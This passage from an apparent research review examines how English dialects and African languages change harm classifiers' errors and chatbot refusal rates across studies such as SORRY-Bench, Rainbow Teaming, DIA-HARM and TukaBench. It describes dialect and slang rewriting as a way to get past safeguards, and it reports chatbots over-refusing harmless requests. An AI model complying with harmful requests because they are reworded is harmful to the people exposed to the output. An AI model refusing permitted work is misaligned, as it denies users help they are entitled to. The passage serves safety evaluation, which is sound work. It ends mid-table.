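Filters have the same problem outside the laboratory. Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors in *DIA-HARM*, a study presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL. They used Multi-VALUE to turn true and false items from nine existing datasets into 194,960 samples in 50 English dialects, including AAE, Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. Seven BERT-type language encoders and three older neural networks had been trained on the task. The other six detectors were general-purpose language models that received only instructions.

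The researchers scored each detector with F1, a measure that penalises both missed disinformation and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Detector | F1 on human-written dialect text | Change from SAE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa (trained) | 96.7 | −1.5 |
| BERT-Large (trained) | 96.6 | −1.5 |
| dEFEND (trained, older design) | 93.9 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-7B (instructions only) | 78.3 | −11.0 |
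| Llama-3.1-8B (instructions only) | 67.2 | −20.1 |

Nine of the ten trained detectors lost 1.4 to 3.6 points on human-written text. The tenth improved by 11.4 points, which Lucas and colleagues treat as an anomaly. On machine-written text, the trained detectors held steady or improved, and all ten scored at least 97 in dialect. The researchers suggest that dialect disrupts the stylistic cues in human disinformation, while the patterns that identify machine-written text survive the rewriting. If so, the detectors may partly be recognising machine writing instead of falsehood.

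The failures were much larger on a mixture of human and machine text. When trained only on Standard American English (SAE), RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa missed 27 and 29 percentage points more of the disinformation in dialect than in SAE. Training on dialect text raised RoBERTa's F1 from 87.3 to 97.1 but barely helped XLM-RoBERTa.

The multilingual encoder mDeBERTa performed best, averaging 97.2 when trained on one dialect and tested on the other 49. Lucas and colleagues therefore recommend multilingual encoders, but their results are mixed. XLM-RoBERTa, which is also multilingual, averaged 39.8 on the same test. When the detectors were trained only on SAE, the English-only BERT-Large scored 97.2 on dialect text, slightly above mDeBERTa's 97.0.

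The results for the general-purpose models need more caution. Some of these models declined to give a verdict on most items, so a low score may reflect missing answers more than wrong ones. Lucas and colleagues also report that Mistral-7B missed 99.3% of the disinformation in dialect, which is incompatible with its F1 of 78.3 on the same test.

The training data affected which kind of error was more common. Detectors trained on SAE missed more human-written disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects. Those trained on dialect text alone raised more false alarms in 43 dialects, and those trained on both SAE and dialect did so in all 50. Among 31,189 errors that the dialect rewriting induced, false alarms outnumbered misses by 6.5 to 1. In 81.4% of those false alarms, the detector's confidence was above 95%. Raising the threshold for flagging a text would therefore remove few of them unless the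 threshold were very high.

Lucas and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because natural dialect differs from SAE in more ways than Multi-VALUE covers. But the estimates could equally be too high. One of their examples turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are", which could confuse a detector for reasons unrelated to any real dialect. Faulty rewrites like this had already exaggerated how much worse BERT did on Indian English questions.

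DIA-HARM also tests whether detectors catch disinformation, not whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. A disinformation detector looks for signs that a claim is false, while a chatbot's safeguards must recognise a request for help with harm. The researchers leave attempts to get past those safeguards to future work. Their results show that rewriting text in dialect can mislead a harm classifier in either direction, but not how often a chatbot would comply.

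### Harmless dialect text flagged as harmful

Most of the older research on dialect and moderation, including several studies of hate-speech classifiers reviewed by Sabadin and colleagues, is about false alarms. In 2019 Maarten Sap's team found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English (AAE). Another team found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets. Part of the bias came from the human labels used to train the models. When Sap's team told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

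Sabadin and colleagues argue that these false alarms have the same cause as the missed harm in low-resource languages. In their account, moderation systems learn to recognise harm by vocabulary, spelling and grammar instead of by what a message does. Such a system flags a friendly message in AAE because it resembles the abuse in the training data. It also misses a threat in a language or style that the training data did not cover, or a polite request that a child keep a conversation secret.

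They point out that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the false alarms. If developers reduce false alarms in AAE by making a filter less sensitive, it may catch less of the abuse aimed at AAE speakers.

Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for false alarms comes largely from English dialects, while the evidence for missed harm comes largely from low-resource languages. The claim that both errors affect the same people is therefore mainly an inference from their supposed common cause.

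Their own test only partly fills this gap, because it covers eleven languages but no English dialect. They ran five open systems on published test cases for hate speech. Some cases were harmless but resembled hate, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or open insults. The table shows results for two of the systems, both safety classifiers built on language models.

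| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard flagged harmless text most often in Arabic, and it missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi. Arabic is the clearest case of both errors affecting the same users. Both systems flagged harmless text least often in Hindi, but they also missed a lot of hate there, so reporting only false alarms would make their treatment of Hindi users look fair.

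Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked the hateful cases above the harmless ones. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. The researchers conclude that all five systems decide largely on surface form. The result fits that explanation, but a system that relied on meaning would also do worse than native speakers if it processed Arabic poorly. Developers had also built three of the systems for a different task, judging requests to chatbots. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have a commercial interest in the view that moderation should focus on behaviour.

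DIA-HARM offers more direct support for English dialects, since its detectors made both errors on the same 50 varieties. RoBERTa raised too many false alarms after training on dialect alone and missed too much disinformation after training on SAE and dialect together. This suggests that the detector had learned to associate dialect features with truth or falsehood, and that the training mixture determined which. However, the text was synthetic, and nobody has run the equivalent test on requests to a chatbot.

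### Refusals of harmless requests

A chatbot can make the same mistake as a filter and refuse a harmless request because of how the user wrote it. In the trait-rating study by Kondapally and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 42% of the prompts with AAE tweets and 39% of those with SAE tweets when it rated tweets one at a time. It refused 11% when it saw both versions together. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 almost never refused.

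The 3-point difference is weak evidence of over-refusal. Counting each of the 2,019 tweets per variety once and ignoring the pairing gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 6 points. The refusals also had little to do with the tweets. Llama usually cited rules against profiling or judging people, and declining to rate a stranger's stupidity is not clearly a mistake. The experiment also used dialect in a quoted tweet but gave the instructions in SAE, so a user who writes a whole request in AAE might get a different response.

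Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give the AAE and SAE versions of a tweet the same scores. Its refusal rate then fell to 5.5% for AAE prompts and 2.9% for SAE prompts. The gap in percentage points hardly changed, but Llama was now almost twice as likely to refuse an AAE prompt as an SAE one.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, developed a better test of how much safety training reduces helpfulness on harmless requests, but they did not apply it to English dialects. They compared English with Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and they list AAE as future work. For each of four open-weight models, they made a second version with its refusal mechanism disabled. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, and a judge chose the more helpful answer. A higher win rate for the version without refusals meant that safety training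 had reduced helpfulness more.

This design separates the effect of safety training from a model's weaker command of a language, because both versions share that weakness. In most cases, users of the other languages lost more helpfulness than English users did and got less protection from harmful answers, which Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. This supports the idea that the same people can face both errors, at least among speakers of other languages. Qwen3 was an exception. Its safety training reduced helpfulness less for some of these users than for English speakers, apparently because its safeguards often failed to activate in their languages.

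On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the difference. The safety-trained models answered but gave less usable or less complete information. A dialect study that only counted refusals of harmless requests would miss this loss. Comparing each model with its unrestricted version on AAE, Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English could detect it, but only if the judge choosing the better answer read those dialects as accurately as SAE.

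## Refusal rates when researchers rewrite the prompts

The most controlled test of whether dialect affects compliance would be to rewrite a set of harmful requests in different dialects with a rule-based tool such as Multi-VALUE, send the original and rewritten requests to several chatbots, and report compliance for each dialect. No published study appears to have done this.

Researchers already have software that can rewrite prompts in English dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) used it to put exam-style questions into six dialects. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends such tools to auditors because their developers built them for dialect and had speakers check the output. Lucas and colleagues used the software to test disinformation detectors, and kept 93.7% of the rewrites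 after automatic quality filtering. The software can also rewrite harmful requests that a language model might refuse to rewrite.

A researcher who tried this would need a large set of requests. SORRY-Bench has 440. If Multi-VALUE changed the same share of them as it did of Ziems and colleagues' reading-comprehension questions, it would change about 376 for Indian English but only 95 for Chicano English. A test on 95 pairs would have a wide margin of error.

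Existing experiments each lack part of this design. In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues sent chatbots harmful requests written in dialects but did not identify the dialects. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) rewrote harmful prompts in five named dialects but tested the safety filters of image generators. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) gave chatbots instructions in AAE and Singlish, but none of the instructions asked for anything harmful.

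### SORRY-Bench and "uncommon dialects"

SORRY-Bench contains ten requests in each of 44 categories, all phrased as grammatical commands. Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 a few examples and had it paraphrase all 440 requests into dialect. They sent both versions to eight of the 56 models in the benchmark and used their fine-tuned Mistral 7B judge to label the responses. Because the judge counts deflection as refusal, the change in the compliance rate is the dialect gap G. The table gives this change and those for two other kinds of rewrite, in percentage points.

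| Model | Compliance, original requests | Change, dialect | Approximate 95% interval | Change, slang | Change, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +14 | 8 to 20 | +12 | +5 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +12 | 6 to 18 | 0 | +1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | +10 | 4 to 16 | +9 | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +6 | 1 to 11 | +3 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | +3 | −3 to 9 | +5 | +8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 0 | −6 to 6 | −11 | +2 |
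| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −1 | −7 to 5 | −4 | −2 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | −9 to 1 | −4 | +12 |

The intervals are calculations from the published rates. They ignore the pairing, because Xie and colleagues do not give the number of mismatched pairs.

GPT-4o helped with about 132 of the original requests and about 194 of the dialect versions. However many requests it helped with in both versions, the lower end of the confidence interval for the increase stays above 5 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation. OpenChat and Llama-3-70B also became clearly more compliant, and GPT-3.5 probably did. The results for the other four models are compatible with no change. The average change across all eight models is 5 percentage points.

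The gap was larger for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, and larger for Llama-3-70B than for Llama-3-8B. This ordering fits the idea that the main effect of dialect is poor comprehension, since weaker models should then deflect more and comply less. But the intervals overlap, and OpenChat, a small model, had the second-largest gap. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a 2026 rerun of the benchmark covers newer ones.

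Judge error is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o's reported compliance rose from 30% to 44% on dialect prompts. On responses that people had labelled, the judge correctly identified 93.4% of the compliant ones and wrongly counted 8.9% of the rest as compliant. At those rates, a reported 30% corresponds to true compliance of about 25%. If true compliance stayed at 25% on dialect prompts, the judge would have to miscount about 28% of the non-compliant responses, three times its usual rate, to report 44%. GPT-3.5's gap is less certain, because a rise in miscounting from 9% to 15% would produce all of it.

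Xie and colleagues also had the judge compare every response with the original request, even when the model had received the dialect version. This partly protects against softened rewrites, because the judge should count a vague, harmless answer as a refusal. It doesn't help if the softened version still led the model to produce the harmful content.

### Which dialects?

Xie and colleagues do not say which dialects GPT-4 wrote in, so the results can't be attributed to AAE, Indian English, Nigerian English or Singlish. They took the label "uncommon dialects" from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which presents an automated search for prompts that get unsafe answers out of a model.

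The search fills a grid of ten categories of harm by ten "attack styles", which include "Uncommon Dialects", slang, technical terms and role play. In each round, one language model rewrites a prompt from the grid to fit a different square, such as fraud in misspelled English. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the square. The search keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer.

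Samvelyan and colleagues list the style without defining it, and they withheld the instructions for the rewriting model to prevent misuse. Xie and colleagues took the same approach to rewriting and do not report having speakers check the dialect versions. GPT-4 may have written AAE, Scots, a mixture, or a caricature. Xie and colleagues released the rewritten requests, so speakers could still sort them by dialect and judge how natural they are.

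The Rainbow Teaming results are not evidence of a dialect gap. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. But only ten of the 100 squares are for dialect, and the search kept the dialect prompts because they drew unsafe answers. It never tested the same prompts in SAE.

The mix of requests in SORRY-Bench also makes the gap harder to interpret. Twenty of its 44 categories fall under "potentially inappropriate topics" or "potentially unqualified advice". Some requests in these categories are plainly objectionable, such as one to promote neo-Nazi groups. Others are for a lease contract or ways to lower high blood pressure, which many developers are happy for a model to answer. Xie and colleagues report the dialect results only for the whole set, so readers can't tell whether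 the 62 or so extra requests that GPT-4o answered in dialect were about bombs and fraud, which would be far more worrying, or mostly about leases and blood pressure.

### Dialect compared with other rewrites

Across the eight models, those that became more compliant with slang also tended to become more compliant with dialect (correlation about 0.75). The correlation between the changes for dialect and misspellings was about −0.3. Eight models are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that GPT-4's dialect rewrites had more in common with its slang rewrites than with misspelled text, perhaps in vocabulary or informal tone. Mistral and OpenChat are partial exceptions, since each was 11 or 12 points more compliant with dialect than with slang.

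SORRY-Bench doesn't include a plain SAE paraphrase to control for GPT-4's rewording. Its other styles give some indication of the effect of rewording, because GPT-4 produced them in the same way. When GPT-4 added technical terms, compliance rose in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points, and in seven of them it rose at least as much as it did with dialect. When GPT-4 turned the commands into questions, compliance fell in six models, by 1 to 13 points. So rewording by GPT-4 doesn't always make models more compliant, but changes unrelated to dialect can affect compliance as much as dialect does, or more.

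GPT-4o's results in other languages make it more plausible that the dialect rewrites softened the requests. Xie and colleagues used Google Translate to put the requests into Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, and GPT-4o's compliance changed by no more than 4 points in each. If its safeguards failed because the language was unfamiliar, compliance should have risen more in Tamil than in a variety of English. Machine translation usually follows the original closely, whereas a paraphrase in dialect has more room to soften a request. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4o to refuse in those languages and not in dialect, which would produce the same pattern. Llama-3-70B's results fit the unfamiliarity explanation, since its compliance rose by 22 to 34 points in the three languages and by 10 in dialect.

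### Harmful image prompts in five dialects

Kim and colleagues named five dialects: AAE, Chicano English, Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts for image generators, which describe a scene instead of asking for advice. GPT-5.4 refused some of the rewrites, so they kept only the 2,216 harmful prompts that it rewrote in all five dialects. This made the comparison between dialects fair, but it probably removed some of the most harmful prompts. They also rewrote 2,400 harmless prompts that they had adapted from photo captions.

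They then ran the prompts through three text filters that can block a request before it reaches the generator. Two filters flagged more harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE. NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier, flagged 71.6% in SAE and 88.1% in AAE, and LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts, flagged 37.3% in SAE and 52.4% in AAE. OpenAI's moderation service flagged fewer in AAE (26.9%) than in SAE (30.0%), and it flagged 25.4% in Jamaican English.

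For OpenAI's filter, the difference between SAE and AAE amounts to about 69 of the 2,216 harmful prompts, so a chatbot that relied on it would receive slightly more harmful requests in AAE than in SAE. A chatbot behind NSFW-T would receive fewer in AAE, but its users would also have more harmless AAE requests flagged. The filter flagged 32.4% of the harmless AAE prompts, compared with 15.6% of the harmless SAE ones.

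The results also varied by dialect. NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Its rate for Indian English was almost the same as for SAE. A single figure for "dialect", like the one in SORRY-Bench, could therefore average opposite effects together.

Kim and colleagues ran two checks that most dialect studies lack. They had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate every dialect prompt back into SAE, and three automatic scorers showed almost no change in meaning or toxicity. They also added random typos to a copy of each SAE prompt until a text-comparison model rated the copy as far from the original as the dialect version was. After subtracting the effect of typos, they still found differences of up to 28.3 points.

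The typo check rules out a general reaction to strange spelling, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. One of the AAE prompts changes "the window" to "da window" and describes an unmade bed as "all messed up". Another describes an exhausted boy as "tired as hell". These respellings and slang phrases are unlike random typos. A filter that associates informal writing with sexual or violent content could react to them without reacting to AAE grammar.

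Kim and colleagues found that dialect had little effect on the image generator, and they trace the problem to the filters that process text. This finding doesn't carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot can understand a request and refuse it, while an image generator draws what it receives and leaves most of the safety decisions to the filters. The study shows that harmful prompts in dialect can get past a widely available filter slightly more often, but it does not measure whether a chatbot would then comply.

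### The "dialect jailbreak" claim

Haq and Saldías make the strongest claim in this literature. They report that instructions in AAE or Singlish act as a "dialect jailbreak" (a way past a model's safeguards) and cut refusals to nearly zero. Their counts do not support this for AAE, and the effect they show for Singlish is too weak to call a jailbreak.

The experiment used 2,219 sentence openings from BOLD, a dataset built from Wikipedia text about gender, race, religion and politics. One of them is "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". The models had to respond to each opening in one sentence. The topics are sensitive, but the prompts are not harmful requests. Only the instruction before each opening changed, and the opening itself stayed in standard English.

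The instruction had six versions. In three, the user wrote in standard English and began by identifying himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. The other three stated no identity and were written in AAE, Singlish and, as a control, standard English. Haq and Saldías tested two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Qwen never refused, so the table gives only Gemma's refusals, out of 2,201 responses per version.

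| Instruction | "Soft" refusals | "Hard" refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| States Black identity, standard English | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| States White identity, standard English | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| States Singaporean identity, standard English | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| No stated identity, standard English (control) | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| No stated identity, AAE | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| No stated identity, Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

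Haq and Saldías base their claim on a regression in which the odds of refusal were 99.88% lower without a stated identity than with one. But the group without a stated identity includes the control, which was written in standard English. The refusal rate for the control was only 4.5%, compared with 20.7% when the user claimed to be White. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came from removing the sentence about identity.

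The last three rows compare the two dialects with the control. Gemma refused 19 more times in AAE than in the control, a difference of 0.9 percentage points with an approximate 95% interval of −0.4 to 2.1, so there is no sign that AAE worked as a jailbreak. In Singlish, Gemma refused 82 fewer times than in the control, a drop of 3.7 points with an interval of 2.8 to 4.7. In Haq and Saldías's own regression, the differences from the control are similar: 0.6 points more refusals for AAE and 3.5 points fewer for Singlish.

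The drop in refusals for Singlish is too large to be chance, but it has little to do with safety. About 98% of the refusals in the study were "soft", meaning that Gemma neither completed the task nor declined on policy grounds. Often it asked for the full prompt, which is a natural reaction to half a sentence and counts as deflection under the definitions used here. There were only five hard refusals in the control, three in AAE and two in Singlish, which is far too few to compare.

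Haq and Saldías defend the broader definition. They note that every instruction used the same sentence openings, so ambiguity in the openings can't explain why Gemma asked for the rest of the sentence so much more often when users stated an identity. They also argue that a user who has to ask twice gets worse service, whatever the model's reason. Both points are fair, and the table gives good evidence of unequal service, since Gemma failed to answer 182 more times when users claimed to be Black than when they claimed to be White. But a model neither applies a safety rule by asking for the rest of a sentence nor breaks one by completing it.

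The keyword list used to detect refusals included phrases such as "please provide", so it also counted requests for clarification as refusals. Two reviewers who checked 504 responses used the same definition and agreed with the list almost perfectly. Their check confirms that the keywords found such replies, but it doesn't show whether the replies came from Gemma's safety training.

### One wording for each dialect

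Even the comparison with the control doesn't isolate dialect, because the instructions differ in other ways. The control reads "Write a short one-sentence response to this prompt:". The Singlish and AAE instructions both begin with a plea for help, and the Singlish one continues with "one short sentence answer for this prompt can". Any of these differences could affect whether Gemma treats the half-sentence that follows as a complete task. The three instructions with a stated identity also contain a plea for help, so the plea alone doesn't prevent refusals, but it may interact with the rest of the wording.

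Each dialect had only one wording, which Gemma received 2,201 times with different sentence openings. The large number of responses makes the estimate for that wording precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary with another Singlish sentence. The statistical intervals above don't include that uncertainty. Testing twenty wordings per dialect with 110 openings each would have required about the same number of responses and also shown how much results vary between wordings.

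The wordings are also doubtful examples of the dialects. Haq and Saldías drafted them with help from a language model and checked them against published descriptions, but not with native speakers. They justify the Singlish instruction by citing the particle "lah", the dropping of "I", and the particle "one", but the instruction they list has "leh" instead of "lah", keeps "I", and uses "one" as a number, in "one short sentence". The AAE instruction has a real grammatical marker in "I'ma" (for "I'm going to") but relies heavily on respellings such as "wif" and "lil'". Haq and Saldías acknowledge that they tested conspicuous cues to a dialect and not the way its speakers write.

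They also report that dialect users received less "sanitised" answers. They used a classifier to estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text speaks negatively about its subject, then subtracted the score of the matching Wikipedia sentence. The result was 0.016 higher for Singlish than for the control, and 0.006 higher for AAE. Differences this small are hard to notice in practice. Their example of a response to dialect is a blunt sentence about a former US congressman's conviction, but their list of responses gives that sentence as Qwen's answer to the standard English control. Gemma's answer in Singlish does not mention his legal troubles.

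A small test with different prompts found no effect of AAE. *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect*, a preliminary post on the forum LessWrong, used GPT-5.1 to convert questions into AAE before a fine-tuning experiment. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered each version ten times, and GPT-4o scored how well the answers matched human values. The scores were nearly identical in the two dialects. However, the questions only give a model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by asking how to make money quickly with little effort. An ordinary model can answer them helpfully without doing anything wrong, so similar scores are weak evidence about requests it should refuse. Haq and Saldías also leave to future work whether their effect extends to malicious requests.

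## Refusal rates when speakers write the prompts

Speakers of a dialect can phrase harmful requests more naturally than software does, and they can ask about the exams, politicians and messaging groups in their own lives. This makes a test more realistic but harder to interpret. If a model helps a Nigerian student cheat in a Nigerian exam but refuses to help an American student cheat in an American one, the reason may be the exam rather than the dialect.

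Few studies have speakers write harmful prompts from scratch in their own dialect. More often, speakers translate existing prompts or correct a machine's draft. For ReDial, for example, hired AAE speakers translated harmless reasoning questions.

### English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They adapted 172 of the English prompts from four existing test sets, replacing generic references with Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and locally available materials. They wrote the other 228 for the study. Because all three versions of a prompt have the same Nigerian setting, local content can't explain a difference in refusal rates between English and Pidgin.

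A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin without machine translation. For Yoruba, a linguist who speaks it natively corrected drafts from Google Translate. The translators were told to keep the harmful intent and not to soften any prompt, but the study does not report that a second speaker checked the Pidgin.

Two native speakers per language scored the responses, and a third person settled disagreements. They recorded whether each response was a refusal, contained harmful content, was helpful, and showed that the model had understood the prompt. The main measure is the share of all responses with harmful content, which corresponds to harmful compliance. The published rates come from a 30% sample of the responses, or 120 for each model in each language.

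| Model | Refused (%), English / Pidgin / Yoruba | Harmful (%), English / Pidgin / Yoruba | Understood (%), English / Pidgin / Yoruba | Pidgin gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 27 / 1 | 13 / 28 / 1 | 99 / 87 / 8 | +15 (5 to 25) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 36 / 0 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 68 / 31 | +15 (4 to 26) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 8 / 0 | 34 / 46 / 11 | 82 / 50 / 8 | +12 (0 to 24) |
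| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 37 / 1 | 18 / 23 / 41 | 50 / 55 / 72 | +5 (−5 to 15) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 67 / 55 | 13 / 12 / 6 | 98 / 98 / 92 | −1 (−9 to 7) |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 4 / 0 | 60 / 48 / 25 | 68 / 52 / 28 | −12 (−25 to 1) |

Averaged over the six models, harmful compliance was 25.7% in English and 31.3% in Pidgin. Only Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 had clearly higher rates in Pidgin than in English. The intervals were calculated from the published rates and don't account for any pairing.

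Llama 3.3 refused almost as often in Pidgin as in English, but it produced harmful content about twice as often in Pidgin. Counting only refusals would have shown little difference between the two. Most of the increase in harmful content came from prompts the model did not refuse, which it was more likely to answer harmlessly in English.

In Yoruba, five of the six models refused 1% of the prompts or fewer, but three of those five also gave much less harmful content than in English because their comprehension of Yoruba was so poor. Llama 3.1 sometimes repeated the prompt over and over, and Aya 101 repeated a greeting. By contrast, GPT-4o mini's refusals fell from 47% to 1% and its harmful responses rose from 18% to 41%, so its comprehension was evidently good enough to produce harmful answers.

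The comprehension scores need some caution. According to the table, GPT-4o mini understood 50% of the English prompts and 72% of the Yoruba ones, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts, so the annotators may have counted short refusals as failures to understand. But Qwen3 refused 34% of the English prompts and still scored 99%, so they can't have done this for every model. The helpfulness scores also look inconsistent. Refusals were supposed to count as unhelpful, but 69% of Gemini's English responses were rated as refusals and 48% as helpful, which adds up to more than 100%.

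### Most of the Pidgin gap comes from stereotypes

The study used 100 prompts in each of four harm categories. The results below pool all six models, with about 180 sampled responses per category in each language.

| Harm category | Refused, English → Pidgin | Harmful, English → Pidgin | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | 52% → 52% | 27% → 27% | 0 (−9 to 9) |
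| Political manipulation | 40% → 32% | 29% → 27% | −2 (−11 to 7) |
| Hate and abusive language | 33% → 27% | 22% → 27% | +5 (−4 to 14) |
| Cultural stereotypes | 18% → 9% | 26% → 44% | +18 (8 to 28) |

Refusal and harm rates were identical in English and Pidgin for harmful instructions, the category closest to requests for help with weapons or fraud. This does not prove equal treatment, because the interval includes gaps of up to 9 points in either direction. For political manipulation, refusals were 8 points lower in Pidgin, which could be chance, and models did not produce more harmful content.

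The only clear gap is for cultural stereotypes, the category where scoring depends most on judgement. A response counted as harmful if it promoted a negative or an overly positive generalisation about a Nigerian group. Anyanwu and colleagues say that every prompt states its harmful intent openly, but one of their Yoruba examples only asks what beliefs exist about followers of traditional religion in Nigeria. A model could answer that question harmlessly, and annotators could disagree about whether a response describes a stereotype or endorses it.

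The two annotators for each language were consistent with each other, disagreeing about harm in only 4.4% of cases in English and 4.7% in Pidgin. But annotators may have held English and Pidgin responses to different standards, and a stricter standard for Pidgin would widen the gap. Bilingual annotators could test this by scoring both sets, with some responses translated into the other language.

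Anyanwu and colleagues conclude that safety training centred on English does not transfer to Nigerian languages. Their Yoruba results support this for several models, but the conclusion is too broad for Pidgin, because Gemini's behaviour barely changed and the gap was concentrated in one category. Also, none of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026.

The study is only indirect evidence about Nigerian English, because Pidgin is a creole and a request in Nigerian English usually looks much more like SAE. The gap for Nigerian English may not be smaller, however, because distance from SAE doesn't reliably predict the size of the gap. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o's compliance rose more for dialect than for Tamil.

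### When local content looks like a dialect effect

Suppose researchers ask Nigerians to write harmful requests in Nigerian English, then compare a model's compliance with these requests to its compliance with an American test set. The Nigerian requests might mention WAEC, a West African school exam, where the American ones mention the SAT. The model might comply with the Nigerian requests more often because its safety training included few mentions of Nigerian institutions, or because those requests were less serious. Both effects would remain if the same people wrote the same requests in Standard American English.

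Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *TukaBench* how large such an effect can be. They took 100 harmful English prompts from JailbreakBench, a widely used test set, machine-translated them into seven African languages and had native speakers correct the translations. They also had two native speakers adapt the English prompts to African settings, then translated those versions in the same way. People in Nigeria wrote a third set of 343 new prompts in English. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as refused, deflected or "jailbroken" (harmful compliance).

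Across 16 models and all three sets, switching from English to African languages reduced refusals from 78.1% to 62.7%. Deflection rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, while harmful compliance rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%. Confused or evasive answers therefore replaced most of the lost refusals. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ten African languages. Models often failed to assist with unsafe prompts because their replies were linguistically inadequate, not because they refused.

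The models refused the adapted prompts less often than the direct translations. They also refused the adapted English prompts less often than the original English ones, a difference that cannot be due to language. GPT-5.2 refused 99% of the original English prompts and 90% of the adapted ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94% and 78%.

Each set exists in both English and the African languages, so readers can separate the effect of language from the effect of setting. The table shows average harmful compliance for the nine models with full published results on both sets.

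| | Original prompts | Prompts adapted to African settings |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| Swahili | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Adapting the prompts adds 11.2 points in English and 9.0 in Swahili. Switching from English to Swahili adds only 2.8 points for the original prompts and 0.6 for the adapted ones. A study that compared only the original English prompts with the adapted Swahili ones would find a gap of almost 12 points and might attribute it to the language.

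Language made a much larger difference than setting in Yoruba, where harmful compliance rose only from 22.4% on the original prompts to 25.4% on the adapted ones. The judge was also less reliable in Yoruba, agreeing with the majority of three native speakers on 61% of responses, compared with 80% in Swahili. Even in Swahili, the judge's errors could easily hide or create a difference of 2 or 3 points.

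The adaptation effect is only partly due to the change in setting. Akinode and colleagues warn that the adapted prompts are richer than the originals and not equivalent to them. One original asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, while its adapted version asks what tactics schools use to cheat in two Ugandan exams, which a journalist could also ask. The 343 new prompts have a different bias. The researchers discarded any that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, which partly explains the low refusal rates on that set.

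A dialect study could use the same design with tighter controls. Each request would need four versions:

- SAE with an American setting
- SAE with a Nigerian setting
- Nigerian English with an American setting
- Nigerian English with a Nigerian setting

The two settings should have the same amount of detail and involve equally serious harm. An American exam would replace a Nigerian one, with the rest of the request unchanged. The difference in refusal rates between the two varieties can then be measured in each setting. If both settings show a similar difference, dialect has an effect of its own. If only the Nigerian setting shows one, the model's safeguards may fail when unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar content occur together.

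Some requests will sound odd in Nigerian English, such as a question about an American exam, so researchers who can test only two versions of a request should use a Nigerian setting in both and vary only the English. This comparison shows whether dialect affects refusal rates for requests that Nigerians might actually make, but not whether local content also weakens the safeguards.

### Hate speech in Singlish

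Of the four varieties, only Singlish has a published comparison close to this kind of test. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) gave six models hateful statements in English, Singlish and three other languages. One task was to turn the statement into an engaging tweet, and another was to reply to it in a conversation. The table gives the percentage of responses that were hateful.

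| Model | Tweet, English → Singlish | Tweet after two hateful examples, English → Singlish | Reply, English → Singlish |
|---|---|---|---|
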